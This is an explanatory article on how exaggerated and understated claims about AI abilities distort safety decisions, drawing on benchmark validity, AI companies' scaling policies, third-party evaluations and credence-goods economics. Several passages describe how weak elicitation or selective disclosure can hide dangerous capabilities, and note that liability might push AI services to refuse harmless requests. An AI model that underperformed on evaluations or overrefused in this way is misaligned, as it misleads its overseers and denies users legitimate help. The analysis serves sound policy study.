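# How exaggerated and understated claims about AI abilities distort safety decisions

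## What is a capability claim, and which safety decisions depend on it?

A capability claim is a statement about what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Some are test scores, such as "the model answers 80% of these chemistry questions correctly". Others describe a feat, such as finding a security flaw in a widely used program. AI companies make many of these claims about their own products and are also the main source of public detail about the risks, according to *Anthropic is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Deccan Chronicle. Customers can do little to correct the claims, because an AI model is largely a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it.

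A safety claim is a statement that a model is harmless enough, or that its safeguards work well enough, for a given use. One example is the claim that a chatbot's filters stop it from helping anyone make a nerve agent. Safety claims are harder to prove than capability claims, because a single success can show that a model is able to do something, but no number of failed attacks shows that the next one will fail.

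Overclaiming means stating more ability, or more safety, than the evidence supports. For example, a company might announce that its model reasons like a scientist because it did well on a multiple-choice science test. Underclaiming means stating or implying less ability than the model has, as when testers give a model one hurried attempt at a task and report that the model can't do it. Both can be unintentional. Hype is overclaiming that is repeated and spreads. The company's claim might appear in an investor's note, then in a newspaper, then in a minister's speech.

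A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred exam questions with an answer key. Elicitation is the work testers do to draw out a model's best performance, for instance by letting it write out its reasoning before it answers. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, admitted that some of its tests for dangerous capabilities had lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

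A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company or a law requires stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give someone with an undergraduate science degree significant help in making a biological weapon.

Companies use capability claims to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Hospitals use them to decide whether to rely on a model, and legislators use them to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act already uses benchmark performance to sort models by risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written after the state's governor asked for expert advice, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. It recommended a "trust but verify" policy, in which companies disclose information and outside evaluators check it, and described thresholds as imperfect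 but necessary.

### What an exam score supports

An accurate test score can still be used to support a false claim. In the Stanford policy brief *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) ask three questions about any claim: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and does the test support the claim? Answering the first question requires distinguishing a criterion, which a tester can measure directly (such as accuracy in arithmetic), from a construct, which nobody can measure directly (such as intelligence). A claim needs more evidence the further it is from what was measured.

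Their worked example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions on which even experts with doctorates score only 65%. Suppose a developer reports a high GPQA score and says that its model has reached graduate-level scientific reasoning. The claim concerns a construct, reasoning. The test consisted of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To judge the match, Salaudeen and colleagues look at five kinds of validity:

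- content validity: the test covers all the relevant cases
- criterion validity: its results agree with a trusted standard
- construct validity: it measures the intended quality and not, say, skill at taking tests
- external validity: the result holds in other settings
- consequential validity: people can use the score without doing harm

They find that GPQA mostly supports the narrow claim that the model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A broader claim, that it can answer graduate-level questions across scientific fields, would need more subjects and open-ended questions. The claim of general reasoning ability is largely unsupported, since it would need evidence from other kinds of reasoning, such as logic puzzles or philosophy, and a comparison with established reasoning tests.

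The paper calls these ratings subjective. A verdict of "unsupported" means only that the evidence doesn't establish the claim. The model may well reason as claimed, so a reader who takes the verdict as proof of inability makes the opposite mistake. The third question applies equally to claims of weakness. A low score from a test with poor elicitation supports the claim that the model failed under those conditions, but not that it cannot do the task.

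### How a threshold turns a test result into a duty

Since 2023 AI companies have published safety frameworks that set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Anthropic (2026) describes the original logic as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company must introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. Under such commitments, a test result has consequences that it would not have in a product announcement.

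Safety decisions depend heavily on how a developer's policy treats unclear results. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive argument that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold. If doubt remained, the model triggered the duties attached to that threshold.

That rule mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model needed the stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, but applied them anyway. They included filter models that read users' requests and the model's replies in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. They also included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained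 model. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy such a large file. Anthropic released a sibling model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older Level 2 standard. The company could loosen Opus 4's protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

Anthropic said only that it could not rule out Opus 4 being able to help someone build a weapon. A headline could easily misreport that as "company admits its AI can make bioweapons" or "no evidence that AI is dangerous".

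By February 2026 the uncertainty had grown. Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models come out before studies of this kind finish. The company concluded that preset thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

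Anthropic then rewrote the framework. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The stated reason is that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six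 months, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each one.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. GovAI was more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also noted that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting. This last point seems the most important here, because crossing a threshold now obliges Anthropic mainly to take the steps it has planned, and to explain and disclose. The framework's protection therefore depends more than before on the accuracy of what the company writes.

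### One claim, from test to decision

One threshold in Anthropic's current policy concerns AI that speeds up AI development. The company considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold, and a doubled pace would give 9 × 9 = 81-fold in the same time.

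Measurement already involves judgment, because nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved without AI. Researchers must estimate that baseline, then separate the effect of automation from that of added staff and computing power. Ordinary benchmarks also require judgment about which tasks to set and how much effort to put into elicitation.

Next the company chooses what to report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2, and METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated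 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

Publication removes more information. Developers usually release a new model with a launch announcement and a system card, which is their technical report on the model. In this case, the public received a redacted report and an outside review that was also subject to redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk, but readers could not retrace how it had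 reached them.

Scripps News then repeated the finding in the summary line of *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which described the company as developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". METR had stressed that much of the evidence allowed several interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. An official who read only the summary line would see a firm number from an independent body and would not know to ask how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

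Decisions followed within weeks. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, says that Anthropic believed, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met it. Zinner points out that both can be true, but the difference has practical effects. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses this threshold, and it is not obvious that a forecast about later models meets that condition. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic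 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### Four kinds of error

Claims can go wrong about ability or about safety, and in either case they can be too high or too low.

| Error | Example | Effect on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability overstated | A company treats a high score on a biology quiz as proof that its model can guide weapons work | Too strict |
| Dangerous ability understated | Testers skip basic elicitation and record a failure | Too weak |
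| Safety overstated | A company tries only crude attacks on its filters and calls them robust | Too weak |
| Safety understated | A reviewer counts the formula of sarin, which any reference book gives, as a serious leak | Too strict |

The table covers only dangerous abilities. Overstating a useful ability, such as skill at diagnosis, encourages wider use instead, because it inflates the benefits that a decision-maker weighs against the risk.

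Understating a model's danger and overstating its safeguards have the same effect on a release decision, because the decision depends on the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. As a simplification, that risk is the harm people could do with the model if it had no safeguards, multiplied by the share of misuse that the safeguards miss. If the harm is 100 units and the safeguards stop 90% of misuse, the remaining risk is 100 × 0.10 = 10. The estimate falls to 5 if testers put the harm at 50, or if they rate the harm correctly but believe that the safeguards stop 95% of misuse. In either case, a company with a limit of 6 would wrongly release the model.

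Together, the two errors bring the estimate to 2.5, a quarter of the true figure. They are quite likely to occur together, because a team without the skill or time to draw out a model's dangerous abilities will probably also fail to find the attacks that defeat its filters.

The opposite pair of errors leads to needless restriction. Salaudeen and colleagues warn of both outcomes, "a false sense of security about unsafe systems or unnecessary restrictions on safe ones". In May 2025 Anthropic knowingly risked restricting Opus 4 unnecessarily. If the model was in fact below the threshold, the protections used some extra computing, were built earlier than necessary, and included filters that occasionally blocked a legitimate question.

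## Why is it hard to check a claim about an AI model, even after using it?

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge search goods, such as clothes, before paying, and experience goods, such as wine, only by using them. They may be unable to judge credence goods even after use. A driver whose car runs well after a repair, for example, still can't tell whether the mechanic had to replace so many parts. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) credits Phillip Nelson with the first two categories, in 1970, and Michael Darby and Edi Karni with adding the third in 1973.

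George Akerlof showed in 1970, with the example of used cars, how badly a market can work when buyers can't see quality. Suppose half the cars on sale are good ones worth $10,000 to a buyer, half are "lemons" worth $4,000, and no buyer can tell them apart. A careful buyer will pay at most the average, $7,000. If the owners of good cars want at least $8,000, they keep their cars, only lemons remain on sale, and the price falls to $4,000. Buyers and owners would both have gained from trading the good cars.

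A used-car buyer learns how good the car is by driving it, but buyers of credence goods may never learn the quality of what they bought. Economists describe this difficulty in two ways. In the version Dulleck and Kerschbamer used in their 2006 survey of the theory, buyers see whether their problem has gone away but don't know which treatment it needed. In the other version, buyers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it, as with tuna sold as dolphin-friendly. Buyers of AI models face both difficulties. A law firm may not know whether its work needs the most expensive model, and it can't tell by looking whether a model sold as safe is safe.

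### Which qualities a user can see

One AI model has qualities of all three kinds.

| Quality | Kind of good | How a buyer finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Price and speed | Search | Reads the price list and times a few requests |
| Everyday usefulness | Mostly experience | Works with the model for some weeks |
| Rare failures | Credence | Often never, because the failure doesn't occur or nobody notices it |
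| Dangerous abilities | Credence | Only through specialist tests |

Rare failures are hard to see partly because each user sees too few answers. Suppose one model makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 answers and another in 1 of every 10,000. Someone who asks each model 200 questions has an 82% chance of getting no serious errors from the first and a 98% chance of getting none from the second. Most such users would therefore see no serious errors from either, although the first model fails ten times as often. To be 95% sure that a model's error rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would have to check about 30,000 answers carefully and find no serious errors.

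It is often hard to tell whether a model's output is correct. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) gives the examples of a fluent answer with invented citations, a program that fails only in unusual cases, and medical advice that persuades a layperson but is wrong. A computer can check some mathematical proofs line by line, but most of what people ask AI for can't be checked this way.

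Ordinary use provides almost no evidence about a model's dangerous abilities. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters learns nothing about whether it could help make a nerve agent. Asking it directly doesn't settle whether it could, because a refusal might mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that a filter blocked the answer.

### Developers who felt faster

People can misjudge whether an AI tool helps them, even after using it. In the first half of 2025, METR tested this with 16 experienced open-source programmers. The developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, according to a later update (METR, 2026), with a confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them roughly 20% faster, overestimating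 its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

Developers could easily make this mistake because they do each task only once. They can't see how the same task would have gone without the AI, so they have to imagine it to make the comparison.

The slowdown finding is out of date because it concerns the tools of early 2025. METR's attempt to update it shows that a measurement can also understate AI's benefit. In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before now needed 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers needed 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. As the tools became more useful, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so the people who expected the most from it stayed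 away. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.

Asking people how much AI helps them is easier than measuring it, but they can overstate the benefit. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The same people put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Both answers can be sincere, because AI can save time on work that adds little value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of days, even though the project hardly needed one. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, gave the lowest estimates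 of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the resulting work of two of them, and was confident that both were overstating.

A newer design gives everyone the same task, which avoids some of these problems, such as participants withholding awkward tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8 / 4.4). However, this figure compares two AI models on one task and doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

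A model's usefulness is only partly an experience good, meaning one whose quality people learn by using it. Users find out whether they like working with a model, but checking a claim like "it doubles our output" requires knowing how much they would have produced without it.

### Advice without an answer key

In *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) tested whether people judge AI better when someone explains how it works. They gave 1,263 people a deliberately simple task. In each of 16 rounds, participants had 60 seconds to guess the number of dots in a picture, which ranged from 942 to 3,084. They then received an algorithm's estimate and could revise their guess.

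The algorithm counted the dots in three small squares and scaled the result up to the whole picture. Its estimates were much too low because it took the squares only from the edges, where the dots were sparse. One group of participants saw a description of the method with the squares drawn on the picture, a second learned the correct number after each round, a third got both kinds of help, and a fourth got neither.

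Participants who had no help could not verify the algorithm's quality, even after using it repeatedly. Those who saw the explanation relied on the algorithm less, so they had apparently noticed the flaw, but their guesses got worse. Those who saw the correct answers also relied on it less, and their guesses improved. When participants saw both, the two effects roughly cancelled out. The explanation probably failed in part because knowing that an estimate is too low doesn't give someone a better one. In the groups that never saw the answers, the flawed algorithm was still closer to the truth than the participants' guesses in most rounds.

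In a revised version of the study, *Advised by an Algorithm*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) draw more cautious conclusions. Much of the harm from the explanation disappeared when they left out some absurdly low guesses, so they now conclude that it "does not improve performance (and possibly hurts)". They also put less weight on calling algorithmic advice a credence good, since people might do better at a different task. Seeing the correct answers still helped. Participants in an additional group, who received both the explanation and the correct answers, followed the algorithm more closely on pictures where it worked well than on those where it didn't. People can learn when to trust a tool if they are repeatedly shown the right answers, but users of AI for difficult work tend to lack those answers.

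Even using a model may not be enough to check a claim about it in a market that changes quickly. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked 330 people to make 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or choose one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were bad. Participants learned after every decision whether the answer was correct, but were then offered ten new systems. This resembles a market in which companies replace their models every few months.

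Participants who saw only the systems' names learned little. When bad systems, or "lemons", were rare, they overestimated the number of lemons and used AI too little. When lemons were common, they used it too much. A label showing each system's accuracy score helped, although a third of the lemons also had high scores. When three in ten systems were lemons, participants with the label earned about 36 more coins per block of ten decisions, slightly more than the reward for one extra correct answer. When nine in ten were lemons, the label brought no clear gain. The label helped by leading people to better systems when they used AI, but they still used AI too much or too little about as often as people without it. One group also saw a second label that identified the good systems with certainty. They still handed over only 57.7% of their decisions, although the AI would almost always have done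 better than they did.

### An experimental market for credence goods

Dulleck and colleagues compared four possible ways to keep sellers honest when buyers can't check quality, using a laboratory market with 936 students. Groups of four sellers and four buyers traded for 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer had either a small problem or a large one, with equal probability, and didn't know which. Treating a small problem cost the seller 2 points, and treating a large one cost 6. A treatment that solved the problem was worth 10 points to the buyer, and one that didn't was worth nothing. Sellers first posted a price for each treatment. If the buyer agreed to trade, the seller learned which problem the buyer had, chose a treatment and charged one of the two prices. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points.

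The experimenters switched four conditions on and off, which gave 16 versions of the market:

- liability: the seller must provide a treatment that solves the problem
- verifiability: the buyer can see which treatment the seller provided, so the seller can't charge for the expensive one after giving the cheap one
- reputation: buyers can recognise sellers they have dealt with before
- competition: buyers can choose among all four sellers

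Dulleck and Kerschbamer's 2006 account of the economic theory implied that either liability or verifiability would be enough on its own. Liability would forbid the most harmful kind of cheating. Verifiability would make sellers charge for the treatment they actually gave. A seller could then post prices of 6 and 10 for treatments that cost 2 and 6 to provide, earning 4 points either way. Buyers could see from the prices that the seller had no reason to cheat, and trade would flourish.

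The results, shown here as the share of the possible gains from trade that participants achieved, were different:

| | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither liability nor verifiability | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Verifiability only | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Liability only | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Liability and verifiability | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

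Liability raised efficiency from 0.18 to 0.84. Verifiability alone did not raise it, because only about 4% of the time did sellers post prices that earned them the same profit on both treatments. They preferred pairs such as 6 and 8, which looked fair but earned them a profit of 4 on the cheap treatment and 2 on the expensive one. Buyers with large problems then received the cheap treatment 60% of the time.

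When reputation was the only protection, buyers traded more often (63% of the time instead of 45%), but sellers treated them no better. Competition in the same market cut the average price paid from 7.08 to 5.35 points but did not change efficiency. The exception was the market with verifiability alone, where competition raised efficiency from 0.16 to 0.34, still far below the level with liability.

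In the market with no safeguards, about a quarter of sellers gave the right treatment in every round, and a similar share always gave the cheap one and charged the high price. Buyers couldn't tell the two groups apart and earned 1.00 points on average, less than the 1.6 they would have received by staying out of the market.

Earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran had found that reputation and competition both work well for experience goods. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a good reputation is less valuable when cheating can go unnoticed. By the same reasoning, competition between AI companies should be reasonably good at improving what users notice but poor at improving the rest. Reputation may work even less well for AI than it did in the laboratory, since the students at least learned after each round whether the treatment had worked.

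The liability result needs more caution, because the laboratory software made it impossible to break the rule, whereas a court has to establish what went wrong and who caused it. Dulleck and colleagues note that this is often difficult in medicine, and that the outcome may depend on the patient's own behaviour. Both problems apply to AI, where the answer depends partly on how the user words the request. Buyers also paid higher prices with liability than without it.

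### What reliability earns

The students sold a treatment that already existed. An AI company must first decide whether to build the more reliable product, and Zhang and colleagues have worked out when that pays. In their economic model, two companies compete, and each chooses between a basic AI service and a reliable one. Suppose that one chooses reliability and the other doesn't. Five quantities then determine what the reliable company earns:

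- v is the benefit to a user of fewer errors
- ℓ is the inconvenience of the reliable service, for example because it is slower
- c is the extra cost of serving one user reliably
- t measures how firmly users stick to one company for other reasons, such as habit or compatible software
- λ (lambda) is the share of users who understand certification, meaning any truthful evidence of quality, such as an audit or a standardised test report

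All users notice the inconvenience, but only the share λ sees the benefit when deciding what to buy. The average perceived advantage of the reliable service is therefore λv − ℓ. Each company sets the price that earns it the most, given the other's price. The reliable company's profit, before the fixed cost of developing its service, is then

(3t + λv − ℓ − c)² / 18t

If both companies offer the basic service, they split the market and each earns t/2.

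Suppose v = 10, ℓ = 2, c = 3 and t = 5, and the company spends nothing on certification to raise λ. Staying with the basic service earns 5/2 = 2.5. If 10% of users understand the evidence, the perceived advantage of reliability is 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, so the better product looks slightly worse to the average user. Offering the better product then earns (15 − 1 − 3)² / 90 = 121/90, or about 1.34. If everyone understands the evidence, the perceived advantage is 8 and the profit is (15 + 8 − 3)² / 90 = 400/90, or about 4.44.

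| Users who understand | Perceived advantage | Price | Market share | Profit before fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 6.67 | 37% | 1.34 |
| 50% | 3 | 8.00 | 50% | 2.50 |
| 100% | 8 | 9.67 | 67% | 4.44 |

Even if reliability costs nothing to develop, it breaks even only when half the users understand. The break-even share is (ℓ + c)/v, the costs of reliability divided by its benefit. These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends strongly on v. If errors cost users five times as much (v = 50), only 10% of them would need to understand. Markets might therefore supply reliable AI without help for expensive, high-stakes work, but fail to do so for cheap mass-market services where each error does modest damage.

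The failure can make everyone worse off. Users who choose the reliable service without understanding the evidence still benefit from its accuracy. Each gains 10 and bears an inconvenience of 2, and the service costs 3 more to provide, so the net gain is 5 per user. With the 37% market share from the first row of the table, this comes to about 1.83 across the whole market, or 1.74 after subtracting 0.09 because some users end up with the company that suits them less. Society would gain from the reliable service if it cost less than 1.74 to develop, but the company that built it would lose 2.50 − 1.34 = 1.16 even if development were free. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap.

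Liability can remove the trap even if users learn nothing new. If a company must pay for the harm its errors cause, the basic service becomes more expensive to offer, and the extra cost of reliability shrinks by the same amount. In the example, expected payments of 4 per user lower this extra cost, c, from 3 to −1. The reliable company then earns (15 − 1 + 1)² / 90 = 2.5, so it breaks even when only 10% of users understand. This agrees with the laboratory result that liability matters most where buyers know least. Zhang and colleagues also warn that too much liability could discourage useful products or make AI services refuse harmless requests.

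The theory has several gaps. Nobody has measured λ for AI. Zhang and colleagues assume that users who don't understand the evidence give it no weight, but some would follow a reviewer they trust. They also assume that certification is truthful, but experiments with auditors paid by the firms they inspect give reason to doubt this. Companies in the model choose only once, so they can't build a reputation. The first two gaps could make the outlook for reliable AI better or worse than in the example, depending on whether users follow good or bad reviewers.

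### Reading a company's silence

An older argument suggests that the difficulty of checking claims should not matter much. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that buyers can learn a product's quality from what its seller leaves out. Suppose five companies have models with safety scores of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and each can publish its true score at no cost. If none did, buyers would assume the average, 6, so the company with a 10 would publish. Buyers would then assume that the remaining companies average 5, so the company with an 8 would publish too. The average of the rest would fall to 4, and the company with a 6 would publish, followed by the one with a 4. Only the worst company has nothing to gain from publishing, so buyers can infer its score from its silence, in a process economists call unraveling.

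If the argument that companies will voluntarily disclose their test results held for AI, governments would not need to require disclosure, and readers could treat every missing result as a bad one. But the argument requires that publishing is free and that buyers can trust the published score, understand what it means, and know when a silent company is withholding a score.

The last condition alone can stop the process at the first step. If only 10% of buyers can interpret a safety score, and the rest assume a score of 6 whatever a company publishes, then a company that scores 10 gains 4 points of esteem from one buyer in ten, or 0.4 on average. If testing and publishing cost more than that gain is worth, even the best company stays silent. Buyers then learn nothing from its silence, because good and bad companies behave alike. Zhang and colleagues cite 2003 work by Fishman and Hagerty showing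 that voluntary disclosure can fail in this way when some customers don't understand it, and that mandatory disclosure can then leave people better off. They add that mandatory disclosure has limits too, since a document that most buyers can't interpret won't discipline the market just because the law requires it.

AI companies can usually choose what to disclose, so they can publish the benchmarks on which a model does well and say little about its weaknesses. A reader who doesn't know which tests exist won't notice that one is missing. Erlei and colleagues describe selective or needlessly complicated disclosure as a common reason why unraveling (sellers disclosing everything because buyers assume the worst about whatever is withheld) stays incomplete.

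Companies also sometimes have good reasons to withhold evidence. A company might leave out details of a weapons test because they would help someone build the weapon, or withhold research results because a competitor could use them, as Anthropic did in the October 2026 assessment of its research speed. Its agreement with METR sensibly gave METR the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still don't know what the hidden evidence was, but they know that it exists and how much it mattered.

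### Where AI differs from car repair

The comparison with credence goods has weak points, some of which make claims about AI easier to check. A patient can't test a surgeon, but anyone can pay to use a public AI model, and a skilled outsider can ask it the same questions the company did. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own daily work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that led its index of general ability, though this finding concerns the needs of one organisation.

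Having many users also helps. Most individuals won't see a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers, but a service that gives a million answers a day will produce about 100 such failures daily. If users recognise these failures and report them publicly, customers as a group can judge a quality that no single customer could. The students in the laboratory market had no such help, since each buyer knew only his or her own history. It is uncertain how much shared information would have helped them. In one of the experience-good experiments by Huck and colleagues, buyers who saw every seller's full record got no better quality than those who saw only their own dealings.

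Both advantages are greatest for ordinary abilities of released models. They don't extend to a model that a company uses only internally, and few outsiders have the expertise to test whether a model can help with weapons. Testing is getting harder even for specialists. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who evaluate public models for METR, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

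Unlike the mechanic in the textbook, who knows what was wrong with the car, an AI company often doesn't know what its model can do. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 without having determined whether it needed the stronger protections. An honest company can therefore still mislead its customers by overstating or understating what its model can do, and rules that punish lying won't correct such mistakes. Rules that make the company pay for harm give it a reason to test more thoroughly, but Dulleck and colleagues point out that sellers who are unsure of the diagnosis and fear a lawsuit tend to provide more treatment than necessary. An AI company in that position would restrict its model too much.

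The most serious mismatch between AI and the theory of credence goods is that the theory assumes the cheated buyer bears the loss. If someone uses a chatbot to plan an attack, the victims are strangers who never chose the product, and the other customers lose nothing. A safeguard that blocks weapons-related requests and sometimes refuses an innocent one gives an ordinary customer the inconvenience ℓ and no personal benefit, so v = 0. With the other numbers from the example unchanged, its perceived advantage is −2 whether 10% of users understand the evidence or all of them do. The company that adds the safeguard earns (15 − 2 − 3)² / 90 = 1.11 instead of 2.5. Even perfectly informed customers would prefer the competitor's unprotected model, unless they cared about the strangers or the law made the company pay for the harm.

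## Who gains from overstating what a model can do, and who gains from understating it?

An AI company has reason to overstate its models' abilities to some audiences and understate them to others. Overstating them attracts customers, investors, staff and the attention of politicians. The company benefits from understating them when a test result would oblige it to pay for safeguards, accept regulation or answer for harm in court.

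Strong claims about AI can attract far more money than they could a decade ago. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) puts private investment in AI at about $93.5 billion for 2022, 18 times the 2013 level. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). Thais describes a "novelty trap" in which funders expect quick results, so researchers exaggerate the speed and originality of their work and say less about its safety and reliability. The Chinese technology company Baidu went further in 2015 and broke the rules of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, to get better numbers for its marketing.

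Most exaggeration doesn't require cheating. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) describes "glosslighting", in which a speaker uses a familiar word in a narrow technical sense. The audience hears the familiar meaning, and the speaker can retreat to the technical one if challenged. One example is an influential paper on making models write out intermediate steps. Its text left open whether the model was reasoning, but its title said the method "elicits reasoning". LaCroix and colleagues add that speakers needn't intend to deceive anyone, because ambiguous words bring rewards either way. Technical language can also understate what a model can do. LaCroix and colleagues call the steps "verbose, intermediate text", which suggests padding, although models solve many more hard problems with the steps than without them.

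Companies can easily understate a model's abilities by testing it less thoroughly. Suppose a company must spend $100 million on safeguards if its model scores above 50 on a weapons test. The model's true score is 55, but a hurried first attempt gives 45. Better elicitation would cost $1 million and could only raise the score. A company that considers only its own finances will stop testing and accurately report that the model scored 45, even though it can score 55. Secrecy has a similar effect, since details that would show how strong a model is may also help competitors.

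A company can have reasons to overstate and understate at the same time. In November 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model probably had not met the company's threshold for speeding up AI research. A day later, it told investors that the company itself had met that threshold. The company limits its duties by saying that the model probably fell short, and it promises growth by reporting progress. Each statement suits its audience, which is a reason to check both but not evidence that either is false.

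### A map of the other interests

AI companies are not the only ones who gain from errors. The table lists plausible gains, and nobody has measured most of them.

| Party | Gain from stronger claims | Gain from weaker claims |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Customers, capital, staff, influence | Fewer safeguards, less regulation and liability |
| Chip makers and investors | More spending on AI | Lighter rules for the products they finance |
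| Makers of competing tools | A larger market | Customers who see no need to switch |
| Academics | Grants and citations | A reputation for debunking |
| Critics | A bigger threat to write about | Readers who want to hear that AI is a fad |
| Safety organisations | Donations and urgency | Credibility with sceptical officials |
| Evaluators | Demand for testing | Good relations with companies that grant access |
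| Journalists | Dramatic stories | Stories that expose a fraud |
| Governments | Grounds for funding or controlling AI | Grounds for leaving it alone |

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies need, so he benefits if people expect a lot from AI and have little fear of it. In The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026), Huang calls the idea of AI wiping out half of all jobs "ridiculous" and says that chief executives who make such claims have a "God complex". Huang has also erred by overstating what AI can do. Thais recalls that in 2017 he said the industry could realise the vision of self-driving cars "right now".

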